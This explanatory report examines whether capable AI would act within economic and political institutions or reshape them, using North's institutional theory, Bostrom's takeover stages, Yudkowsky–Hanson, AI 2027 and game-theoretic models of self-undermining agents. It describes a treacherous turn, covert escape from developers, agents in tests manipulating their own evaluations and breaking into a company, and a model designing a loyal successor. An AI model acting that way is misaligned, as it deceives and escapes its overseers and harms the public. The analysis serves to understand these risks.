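# Would capable AI change how economic and political institutions evolve, or work within them?

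## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A program that buys and sells shares on a stock exchange works under the exchange's rules. It sends orders in the required format, pays the fees and stops when the exchange halts trading. It may trade far better than any person without changing the rules. Now suppose that such programs come to do most of the trading. The firms that own them supply most of the exchange's income and take seats on the committee that writes its rules. The committee, which used to meet twice a year, now revises the rulebook every week, working from drafts that AI systems prepare. The programs still follow the rules, but different people write them, through a different process, and a small investor who wants to object to a change has a few days to do so.

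Economists, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether capable AI would only operate inside markets, courts and governments, or would also change how their rules are written. The disagreement is hard to follow without a definition of an institution and an account of how institutions change even when AI isn't involved.

### North's account of institutions

In this report, an institution is a lasting set of rules and practices that organises how people deal with one another, such as a market, a court, a tax system or peer review. Studies of institutions usually start with the work of the economic historian Douglass North, whom Bates, in *The New Institutionalism*, names as the most likely founder of the field. In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992), North called institutions "the rules of the game in a society". They include formal rules such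 as statutes, informal constraints such as norms and conventions, and the ways people enforce both. Firms, political parties, regulators and universities are organisations, which North treated as the players of the game. For example, the company that runs a stock exchange is an organisation, while the exchange's rulebook, its traders' habits and the penalties for cheating together form an institution.

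People need such rules because dealing with others is costly. Someone who buys twenty oranges for juice cares about the flavour and the vitamin C, but pays by the orange and cannot cheaply measure either. Trust can be enough between relatives or regular customers, but strangers need detailed contracts and a court to enforce them. Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and monitoring and enforcing agreements. North and John Wallis estimated that the transaction costs that pass through markets equalled 45 percent of US gross national product in 1970. This money pays for the work of bankers, lawyers, accountants, clerks and managers. Much of that work consists of reading, checking and negotiating, so AI is directly relevant to institutions.

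In North's account, change begins when someone in an organisation sees a better deal under a different arrangement. The most common outside cause is a shift in relative prices, meaning what one thing costs in terms of another. If software could read a contract for a cent while an hour of a judge's time cost as much as before, firms would write more contracts and judges would become the scarce resource. A firm in that position will weigh striking new bargains within the existing rules against spending money to change the rules. Those who lose out in the market have a particular reason to try politics. Who succeeds depends on bargaining power. North wrote in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), that formal rules serve "the interests of those with the bargaining power to create new rules", and he saw no reason to expect the result to be good for society as a whole.

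Most change is also small. Organisations that grew up under the old rules have a stake in keeping them, and rules interlock, so altering one upsets others. North uses the term path dependence for this influence of the past on the present. His main example contrasts England with Spain. In England, Magna Carta, secure property rights and Parliament's victory in 1689 built on one another. Spain's centralised bureaucracy reappeared in its American colonies and shaped them for three centuries. Even a revolution changes less than its leaders hope, because they can replace statutes overnight but not norms. The direction of change can shift when an outside event weakens the established organisations and strengthens others with different interests.

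North's theory would apply to AI too. AI would change relative prices, the affected firms and agencies would bargain over how to respond, and the rules would change gradually. But the theory also supports a more dramatic forecast. North held that the speed of economic change depends on how fast people and organisations learn, and that its direction depends on which kinds of knowledge they expect to be rewarding. If a few firms controlled software that learns quickly, it would affect both the speed of change and the balance of bargaining power. Norms change slowly and would have the opposite effect. North's framework does not settle which effect would be stronger, and he said in his Nobel lecture that economics had no theory of how economies change over time comparable to its theory of markets.

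*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a work on economies made up of AI agents, objects that North's stress on individual choice and path dependence doesn't help anyone design an institution from first principles. That is fair, but it matters more to designers than to people classifying AI's effects on existing rules. Bates makes a more troublesome complaint, that people in the field still disagree about what counts as an institution.

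### Three degrees of change

In a block of flats with house rules, a resident who parks in the bay the rules assign to her, or argues with a neighbour about what the rules mean, is acting under them. When the residents vote at their yearly meeting to set aside two bays for charging electric cars, the usual body amends a rule in the usual way. But if most residents, tired of meetings, sign their votes over to the managing agent, the agent can call a vote and win it in an afternoon, and house rules that cost the agent money tend to disappear. The residents' association still exists and its constitution is unchanged, but the process of amendment has changed in who influences it, how fast it runs, and which rules survive.

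Acting under rules and amending them in the usual way both count as working within institutions. The managing agent's takeover is a change in how institutions evolve. The question is whether AI causes changes like this.

North came close to this distinction in his list of how formal rules change. Legislatures pass statutes, courts alter the common law, agencies issue regulations, and constitutional changes "alter the rules by which other rules are made". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities sustain cooperation, separated operational, collective-choice and constitutional rules. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) uses her scheme to separate decisions about who holds authority from decisions about everyday dealings. The scheme fits the block of flats closely but not perfectly, because Ostrom was sorting rules and the managing agent took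 control without any rule changing.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters the process by which institutions evolve. A drastic law that a parliament passes in the usual way is still an ordinary amendment, while a small change in committee procedure may shift power for decades. Changes in the process can also happen without AI and can be good, as with Parliament's victory in 1689. Speed is the hardest of the three marks to judge. Developers can update an AI system in days, while legislation and norms take weeks, months or years to change (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*). A regulator that keeps up by working overtime has barely changed the process, but if it can keep up only by letting AI systems draft and check its rules, some influence has passed to whoever builds and runs those systems.

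### Isolated and embedded analysis

Two habits of reasoning lead people to different answers. Isolated analysis means working out what one AI system could do if the rest of the world stayed fixed or reacted little. Embedded analysis means studying AI systems together with the people, organisations and other AI systems that respond to them.

The habit of considering AI in isolation goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it, teaching it how it worked and asking it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Science would then develop explosively. The machines would also need to offer political and economic advice, if only to make up for problems they had caused, such as overpopulation once disease was gone and unemployment once robots did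 the work. Good wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed, the two machines would hold a summit conference and decide to merge. He guessed the date would be 1978. Institutions play only a small part in this early account. The United Nations takes charge of the machine but otherwise stays as it was in 1962, and the two governments have no further role once their machines begin to confer.

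Three years later, Good published the version that people remember, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In a line quoted on organism.earth, he wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

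The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He described its arrival as "a throwing away of all the previous rules", which might take only moments. By rules he meant mainly the regularities on which people base their expectations, though laws would presumably be thrown away too. He did consider how institutions would respond beforehand, and argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a state that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This is a serious argument about competition among governments and firms. However, Vinge stops reasoning about their responses once the superhuman machine exists, and instead offers analogies with how humans treat animals.

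Trivedi and colleagues find the same habit in how developers train and test AI systems. They say developers assume that a system's actions do not affect its surroundings, that the world after its release will resemble the data from before it, and that other actors are objects to predict rather than players who respond. Each assumption fails when rivals adapt or authorities rewrite the rules, as financial regulators have repeatedly done for trading algorithms.

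Embedded analysis comes from economics and political science. It draws on North's account of players who respond to one another by bargaining over rules, and on Herbert Simon, who worked in both fields and in computer science. Simon argued that people can process only a little of the information they need, so they rely on markets and bureaucracies to do much of the processing for them. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi extend this argument to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026). A price reduces a mass of facts about production to one number, official statistics reduce a population to categories, and a language model condenses an enormous body of text. They therefore class AI with markets, bureaucracy and democracy as a "social technology", a systematic means of reorganising relations among people. They want researchers to study what happens when AI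 collides with the older social technologies. In their view, the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution.

This is so far more a research agenda than a set of findings. Empiricrafting's *Can political science contribute to the AI discourse?* observes that economists generally treat AI as an input into production. In *AI as Governance*, Farrell found that political scientists had said remarkably little about it. He proposed that they study AI both as a tool that existing markets, bureaucracies and democracies use and as an emerging form of governance. This resembles the distinction between working within institutions and changing how they evolve. In a 2025 talk, published on Programmable Mutter as *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell conceded that the social sciences were nowhere near ready for this work.

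Isolated analysis leaves out the responses, though its defenders can reply that a large enough lead would make the responses come too late. Embedded analysis draws its lessons from technologies that people operated, and can miss the case in which one actor gets so far ahead that bargaining stops. It can also assume that the actors are human. Törnberg points out that human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) calls the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived", a position that was easier to defend in March 2025 than it is now.

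### AI agents in late 2026, and four answers

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as buying, writing code or sending messages. According to Törnberg, agents in science now search the literature, form hypotheses and test them in experimental biology, run analyses, write manuscripts, operate instruments and evaluate research. Agents also organise themselves. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to work in isolation, found an unauthorised channel and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks, developed shared conventions and tried to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the tests. The agents' conventions look much like North's informal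 constraints, and no person designed them. But breaking into a company violates existing rules without by itself changing how anyone makes new ones.

People who ask what such systems will do to institutions tend to give one of four answers. The most dramatic is that institutions will be unable to resist a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario, it takes control through what *Superintelligence 8* lists as "superpowers", including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. Second, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology", expect institutions to determine the pace of change, because organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around any powerful tool. Third, others would make AI systems lawful participants, with property and contracts of their own. North's remark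 that political institutions are stable only if organisations have a stake in them gives this hope some support. Fourth, some fear gradual disempowerment, in which institutions continue but people lose influence over them as institutions come to need people less. Vinge touched on this in 1993, when he repeated the engineer Eric Drexler's quip that governments with sufficiently advanced technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

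## A single superintelligence that overpowers every institution

The best-known account of a machine that institutions cannot resist is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It predates large language models, and some of its technical detail is out of date. Later writers have replaced much of that detail but mostly kept the structure of the argument.

Bostrom's central term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Such leads are rare. Even when only the United States had atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, it did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own. Bostrom thought a human organisation might hold back even with a decisive lead, because its leaders fear failure and need the cooperation of people who may refuse. A president, for example, needs officials, soldiers and voters. A machine that runs as thousands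 of copies of itself may not need anyone else's cooperation, in which case institutions would not restrain it from within as they do powerful states.

### Bostrom's four stages

According to *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to the book, the takeover has four stages. In the first, before the AI is dangerous, researchers build a "seed AI", a program that can work on its own design, and it becomes increasingly useful to them. People still do most of the work, and the project pays salaries, buys computers and signs contracts like any other laboratory.

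The next stage is recursive self-improvement, in which the program becomes the main source of its own progress and sets off an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. Besides the superpowers of hacking, strategy and social manipulation, it may acquire those of raising its own intelligence, developing technology and making money. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation combined can do, so a program that hacks better than any person or any single intelligence agency would still fall short.

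In the third stage, covert preparation, the AI works out a long-term plan and hides it. It behaves as its developers wish while they can still switch it off, and pursues its own goals once they can't, a change that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. If necessary, it escapes from their control. To show how software might start to act on the physical world, Bostrom uses an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The program emails orders for custom DNA to commercial laboratories, then pays someone to combine the deliveries or tricks them into doing it. The result is crude molecular machinery that can build better machinery.

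The last stage, overt implementation, begins when the AI no longer needs secrecy. It may use weapons it has prepared to attack people and any computer systems that could oppose it. Or it may ignore people and cover the planet with its own factories, which would kill them anyway. Courts, markets and parliaments then end because nobody is left to run them.

### The argument in four premises

A critic can pick holes in the DNA parcels without touching the argument, which has four premises:

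1. An AI system improves itself much faster than technology ordinarily advances.
2. It has a lead over its rivals, and they don't catch up in time.
3. It has means of acting in the world, through machines or through people.
4. Institutions respond too slowly to stop it.

If all four are true, one system gains a decisive strategic advantage. Whether it would then harm anyone depends on its goals.

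The premise that institutions are slow depends almost entirely on the premise of rapid self-improvement, because institutions are slow only relative to the pace of AI progress. If an AI system went from ordinary to overwhelming in a weekend, there would be no point in studying legislatures, regulators or rival firms, since none of them could act in time. If the same change took ten years, the claim that institutions respond too slowly would be a forecast about politics and would need evidence about politics.

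Bostrom gave speed a chapter of its own, and wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making an AI more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make further gains. Suppose the AI supplies most of the effort, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If gains stay equally hard, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If they get harder in proportion to its intelligence, the two effects cancel and it improves at a constant rate, with no intelligence explosion. If they get easier, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

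Bostrom expected effort to rise and recalcitrance to fall. As *Superintelligence 6* explains, a project can buy far more hardware, success attracts investment, and past a "crossover" much of the effort comes from the AI itself. He concluded that the transition would probably take minutes to years, but not decades. That range is enormous for institutions, which can't convene a court in a few minutes but can pass a law, fight an election over it and repeal it within a few years.

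The size of the capability gap that a lead creates also depends on the speed of progress. If a leader is L months ahead and capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable (2^6) if capability doubles every month, but only about 1.4 times as capable (2^0.5) if it doubles every year. Likewise, under monthly doubling, a law that takes six months to pass will govern systems 64 times as capable as the ones its drafters studied.

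These figures are only illustrative. Capability has no agreed unit, and a system that scores 64 times higher on some scale may have much less than 64 times the power. The calculation also compares the leader with only one rival, while a system with Bostrom's superpowers must exceed the rest of civilisation combined, including every other laboratory and all the people who use their products.

### Two versions from 2025

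*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adapts the argument to systems that developers train rather than design by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and the system may end up with goals that its developers did not choose and cannot see. In the book's story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, obtains money, works through people who mostly don't know whom they are helping, and spreads a disease that makes societies depend on AI for treatment and labour. Sable does much of this before it is vastly more intelligent than people, so the story depends less on rapid self-improvement than Bostrom's does and more on the AI's means of acting in the world.

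Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a person playing chess against a far stronger program, who cannot predict its moves but can predict the result. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the details of Sable's plan. But the comparison leaves out most of what institutions do. A chess player cannot change the rules halfway through, bring in a second program or confiscate the opponent's pieces. A strong enough opponent would foresee such responses too, but it would have to be stronger than everyone who might respond, and that is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares think institutions cannot cope with a superintelligence but can prevent one, so they want governments to agree on a worldwide ban and enforce it.

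*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), gives institutions a much larger role. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. The authors have since explained that, at the time of writing, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

In the story, AI assistance makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, three times in January 2027, ten times in June and about fifty times in September. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at thirty times human speed, but its research on algorithms goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research hold it back.

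OpenBrain's lead is short. Its American rivals start three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, receives a stolen copy of OpenBrain's model in February 2027 and is two months behind in August. But by September OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead amounts to more than eight years of progress at the old pace.

Governments respond throughout. After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. Rival American firms press for regulation to slow OpenBrain, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders,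 which must decide whether to keep using the model.

*AI 2027* has two endings from this point. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it. The successor mostly follows the rules, and it gains influence in Washington by giving excellent advice and trading favours. Officials come to rely on it, and it kills humanity only after it has enough robots to manage without people. In the other ending, the committee slows down and brings in outside researchers, and the resulting superintelligence is loyal to a small group of officials and executives.

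Agent-4 is the same in both endings until the committee votes, so the committee decides the outcome. Institutions in this version act repeatedly, but competition with China pushes them towards taking risks, and their growing dependence on the AI's advice lets it influence what they do next. The AI's rise is more like that of the managing agent who collects the residents' votes than a conquest. It first works under existing rules, then gains influence over how officials change them, and only at the end destroys the institutions that made the rules.

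In July 2026 two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, called for an international deal to slow the AI race. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they want superintelligence to arrive over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of in a single year. The extra years would help only if institutions could use them, so the proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that institutions are helpless.

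### Hanson's objection to a lone leader

The economist Robin Hanson disputed one AI's lead over the rest more than the speed of its progress. Starting in 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether AI would "go FOOM", by which Yudkowsky meant a fast, local jump. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, in which "fast" means weeks or hours, and the system can soon deliver technology that would take humans decades.

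Hanson based his argument on how innovation has usually worked. A useful product combines many small improvements, and no firm invents most of those it uses. Firms specialise, buy parts and ideas from one another, and hire one another's staff. Secrets leak as rivals take products apart and engineers change jobs. A firm that tried to do everything itself would fall behind the firms that trade. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists his post "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky means economic self-sufficiency) among the main exchanges. Hanson allowed that growth might become extremely fast, with the world economy doubling in months or even weeks. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, and a fast economy would still need prices, contracts and property. On this view, institutions would be under great strain but would still matter.

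Yudkowsky answered that self-improvement breaks the historical pattern. A firm that invents a better loom still relies on the same human brains to invent the next one, whereas an AI that improves its own reasoning also gets better at improving itself. He pointed to evolution, in which fairly modest changes to the brain gave humans abilities that chimpanzees could not match or get through trade. AI systems with different internal designs might have little to exchange, and a leader could keep its best system to itself. If progress is fast enough, even a short lead leaves a large gap, which supports his view. For example, if leaks cut a six-month lead to four weeks but capability doubles every week, the leader is still 16 times as capable as its rival.

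The AI systems that companies later built don't fully match either side's view. Yudkowsky has said that deep learning, the method behind today's models, became powerful and general sooner than the view he defended against Hanson implied. But this happened without a machine redesigning itself in isolation, and several firms built such systems at about the same time with similar methods, much as Hanson would have expected.

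### The premises in late 2026

The most direct evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. Between August and October 2026, a METR team studied research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, using internal performance data, computing budgets, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

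*AI 2027* assumes that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and additional computing power for the rest. If research on algorithms goes three times as fast while computing power grows as before, the overall pace doubles (half of three plus half of one). In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches that pace in January 2027. METR's estimate puts Anthropic there by October 2026, somewhat ahead of the scenario. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also places the result several months ahead.

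In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, calculated how much help the researchers must be getting. She estimated that for overall progress to double, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so the researchers' effective labour must have grown four to nine times. She raised the figure to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

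On these figures, most of the effective labour at Anthropic already depends on AI, which comes close to Bostrom's crossover. Yet overall progress has only doubled, because experiments need chips and new ideas get harder to find. An intelligence explosion within days therefore looks unlikely from here, though one over months remains possible. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and if each gain speeds up the next, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

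Part of the faster progress may come from people changing how they train and run models, rather than from AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, found acceleration on three of four measures. It began around the time that companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and used more computing power to run them.

The evidence on leads favours Hanson, at least in calendar time. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four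 to seven months behind the leading models on hacking tasks in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, came out in June and did about as well on narrow tasks as a leading model from February.

A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability. If the leaders now improve twice as fast, they advance as far in four to seven months as they used to in eight to fourteen. The capability gap may even have grown while the lag shrank. If capability used to double once a year and now doubles twice a year, a six-month lead now makes the leader twice as capable as its rival, up from 1.4 times. That is far from 64, but it is a change in the direction Yudkowsky predicted. AISI also cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

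Comparisons of released models also miss what companies don't release. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but that Anthropic's internal models undermine this argument. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could use its methods, as Hanson's argument requires, and that secrecy can delay them, as Yudkowsky's requires.

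AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, tested in a simulation with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest test network without human help. Such hacking makes the covert stage of Bostrom's scenario more plausible. But it falls far short of what he calls a superpower, which would have to beat all the world's defenders together, including those who use similar models to find and fix weaknesses first.

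### A takeover that needs banks and employers

Bostrom's AI destroys institutions in the last stage of its plan, but the stage before works only if many of them keep functioning normally. The money it makes is useful only because banks keep accurate accounts and sellers accept payment. The people it hires work because they expect wages. Persuading an official helps it because other people obey that official's orders. Even the parcels of DNA depend on laboratories that fill orders and couriers that deliver them.

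If asked how institutions would respond, people who defend the scenario can reply that a careful AI would give them nothing to respond to. Human spies and embezzlers have worked undetected inside governments and banks for years. An AI that needed only one laboratory order and one paid helper could keep its activity within the range of ordinary business. Institutions react to what people notice, and the scenario assumes that the AI can hide its actions better than people can detect them.

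This is a good reply when the AI needs very little. But an actor trying to overpower the rest of civilisation normally needs a lot of electricity, chips, factories and labour. Buying that much raises prices and attracts competitors. Banks ask where large sums come from, many DNA suppliers screen their orders, and a trick that works once may prompt a rule against it. As with any strategy, other actors would respond to the AI's success and so change the conditions that made its plan work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what limits any actor lies outside its intelligence, such as the time needed to test things in the real world.

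Bostrom gets around this with a secret invention. If molecular machinery can grow from a few parcels into an industry, the AI can leave the human economy before anyone sees what it is doing. A scenario with such an invention requires less explanation of institutions but much more of chemistry and engineering. Without the invention, the AI has to expand through markets and governments, so a forecast of its success has to include how banks, regulators, rival firms and the AI systems they use would behave. *AI 2027* attempts such a forecast, which makes it more persuasive but also adds more points where a different decision would change the ending.

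Fast progress could also transform institutions without any AI seizing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI takeover as one of many challenges, along with a takeover by the people who control superintelligence and the need for new norms and laws. Someone who believes AI will rapidly improve itself can therefore still expect institutions to matter a great deal.

Leaving institutions out of the analysis makes sense only once one system moves faster than anyone can react and no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Until then, the system has to deal with people who can refuse, compete or change the rules. In late 2026, AI research at one leading company is going about twice as fast as before, its rivals are close behind, and every leading system runs on chips that people make, power and pay for. Institutions can still respond under these conditions, though on Cotra's extrapolation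 they may have only about a year to do so.

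## Booking agents that spoil their own results: why other actors' responses matter

The kind of takeover Bostrom describes succeeds only if other actors respond too late. Trivedi and colleagues examine what happens when people, organisations and other AI systems respond in time and spoil what an AI was doing.

A hypothetical example is set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, when three competing AI systems are booking restaurant tables. Each tries to get as many confirmed seats as it can for its users and learns to make phantom bookings, which hold tables that may go unused. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by accepting more bookings than there are seats. Pricing algorithms treat the bookings as demand and raise prices. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables, there are surge prices for seats that don't exist, and hundreds of people can't get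 dinner, even though every system has done exactly what its developers asked.

Selfish agents alone would not produce this result. A restaurant that correctly predicts its no-shows can overbook and still fill the room, as airlines do with their planes, so the evening goes wrong only because the overbooking and the no-shows don't match. But the example does illustrate Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. A confirmed booking used to almost guarantee a table. Once restaurants overbook, it is less reliable, and the agents can collect more confirmations than ever while their users go without a table.

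### From a fixed environment to a game

Researchers usually model an agent that acts step by step with a Markov decision process. For a booking agent, each state in the set S describes which tables are free and what time it is, and the set of actions A includes booking, waiting and cancelling. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s,a) is the reward for taking that action in that state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and the policy's score J(π) is its expected total discounted reward. Developers look for the policy with the highest score. This search makes sense because P and R stay the same whichever policy the agent follows.

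A Markov game has n actors, each with its own actions, rewards and policy. What happens next depends on what all of them do, so actor i's score, Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ), depends on everyone's policy. A policy can therefore be best only against particular policies of the other actors.

Suppose that clicking on a free table at noon has always secured it nine times in ten. A company releases an agent that clicks at noon, rival companies copy it, and soon the same click in the same state works one time in ten. In symbols,

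P_π(s′|s,a) ≠ P(s′|s,a)

where the subscript marks probabilities that depend on the policy the company released. Trivedi and colleagues call this endogenous non-stationarity. "Non-stationarity" means that the environment changes, and "endogenous" means that the agent's own policy caused the change, through other actors' responses. A storm that keeps diners at home also changes the environment, but it would have come anyway.

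The result is a train-test-deploy gap:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J_train is the agent's score on data from before its release, and J_deploy is its score once others have responded. Developers normally test a system on old data held out of training. This doesn't reveal the gap between the two scores, because nobody in the old data was responding to the new agent.

Statisticians and computer scientists already had a name for a narrower version of the problem. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. House-price estimates from the property site Zillow affect what buyers pay, to take an example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). Traffic forecasts can defeat themselves, since drivers who hear that a road will be clear may fill it. In the formal version, releasing a model f produces a distribution of data D(f), and the model's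 performative risk is its average error on that distribution:

PR(f) = E[ℓ(f, z)], with z drawn from D(f)

Here ℓ measures the error on one case z. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the result as a loop in which developers fit a model, its release shifts the data, and they have to refit it. Trivedi and colleagues extend the idea from single predictions to sequences of actions, and from a population that shifts as a whole to several actors with their own aims.

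### When trying harder earns less

Imagine a dial, θ, that sets how hard an agent exploits a pattern in the data. Trivedi and colleagues call a policy self-undermining if the adjustment that most improves its score in training lowers its score after release. In their notation, ∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0, which means that the two scores pull the dial in opposing directions. Their Proposition A.4 gives four conditions under which this can happen:

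1. Other actors choose their best response to the agent's policy.
2. Their response changes smoothly as θ changes, without sudden jumps.
3. The pattern depends on others behaving as before. If they did, turning up θ would raise the score after release as well as the score in training.
4. The others' adaptation harms the agent.

If these conditions hold and the responses grow steeply enough with θ, the policy undermines itself. The proof splits the effect of raising θ into two parts. The direct effect is positive by the third condition. The indirect effect is the harm from each unit of response multiplied by the extra response that a higher θ provokes, and it is negative by the fourth condition. If the response grows steeply enough, the indirect effect outweighs the direct one.

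An invented example shows how much depends on "steep enough". Suppose the agent's payoff is 10θ − a, where a = kθ² is the loss that other actors' response causes the agent, and k measures how strongly they respond. Past data contain no response to this agent, so a prediction based on them would be a payoff of 10θ.

| θ | Payoff expected from past data | Payoff after release, k = 1 | Payoff after release, k = 0.2 |
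|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 | 67.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 80 |

With k = 1, the payoff after release peaks at 25 when θ is 5 and falls to 16 when θ is 8. Over the same range, the payoff expected from past data rises from 50 to 80, so a developer who trusted that data would keep raising θ. With k = 0.2, the payoff after release is still 67.2 at θ = 8 and doesn't peak until θ reaches 25, because the peak is at θ = 5/k. An agent that others can barely affect may therefore never reach the point where trying harder lowers its payoff.

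The proposition therefore shows little more than that strong enough responses outweigh the gains. It does not establish how strong the responses will be. Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable systems to provoke sharper responses, because deeper exploitation gives others more reason to adapt. But others may be unable to respond, and greater capability may also help an agent hide what it is doing or move on before anyone reacts.

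How quickly the other actors respond matters as much as how strongly they respond. Suppose a pattern lasts ten weeks and the others respond with k = 1, but only after a delay. An aggressive agent (θ = 8) earns 80 a week before they respond and 16 a week afterwards, while a moderate one (θ = 5) earns 50 and then 25. If the response takes one week, the moderate agent earns more in total, 275 compared with 224. If it takes five weeks, the aggressive agent earns more, 480 compared with 375. Their totals are equal at a delay of about 2.3 weeks. An agent that can find a new pattern every few weeks would avoid most of the losses caused by the others' responses.

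The self-undermining property can't refute the takeover scenario's premise that institutions respond too slowly, because the property appears only when institutions respond quickly enough.

### How restaurants and shops responded

Booking bots are older than AI agents, so there is some evidence about how quickly people respond to them. In The Star's *Restaurant owners are fed up with reservation-hoarding bots* (2023), the co-owner of the New York bar Double Chicken Please says bots and brokers began making bookings soon after the bar won an award. Staff learned to recognise the accounts by their jumbled email addresses, invalid credit cards and runs of prime-time weekend bookings.

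Businesses acted first. The bar's other founder told Resy, a booking platform, that the bar had introduced a fee of $2.50 per person and was working with Resy to cancel bots' reservations. At that price, an agent that books ten tables for four to use one would pay $100. Resy also set up a task force, which it says halved no-shows caused by bots. According to Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*, Resy put the share of its restaurants with the problem at under 2 percent. These are Resy's figures about its own service, but they suggest a large k at low cost. New York State regulated the trade in 2024 with its Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act.

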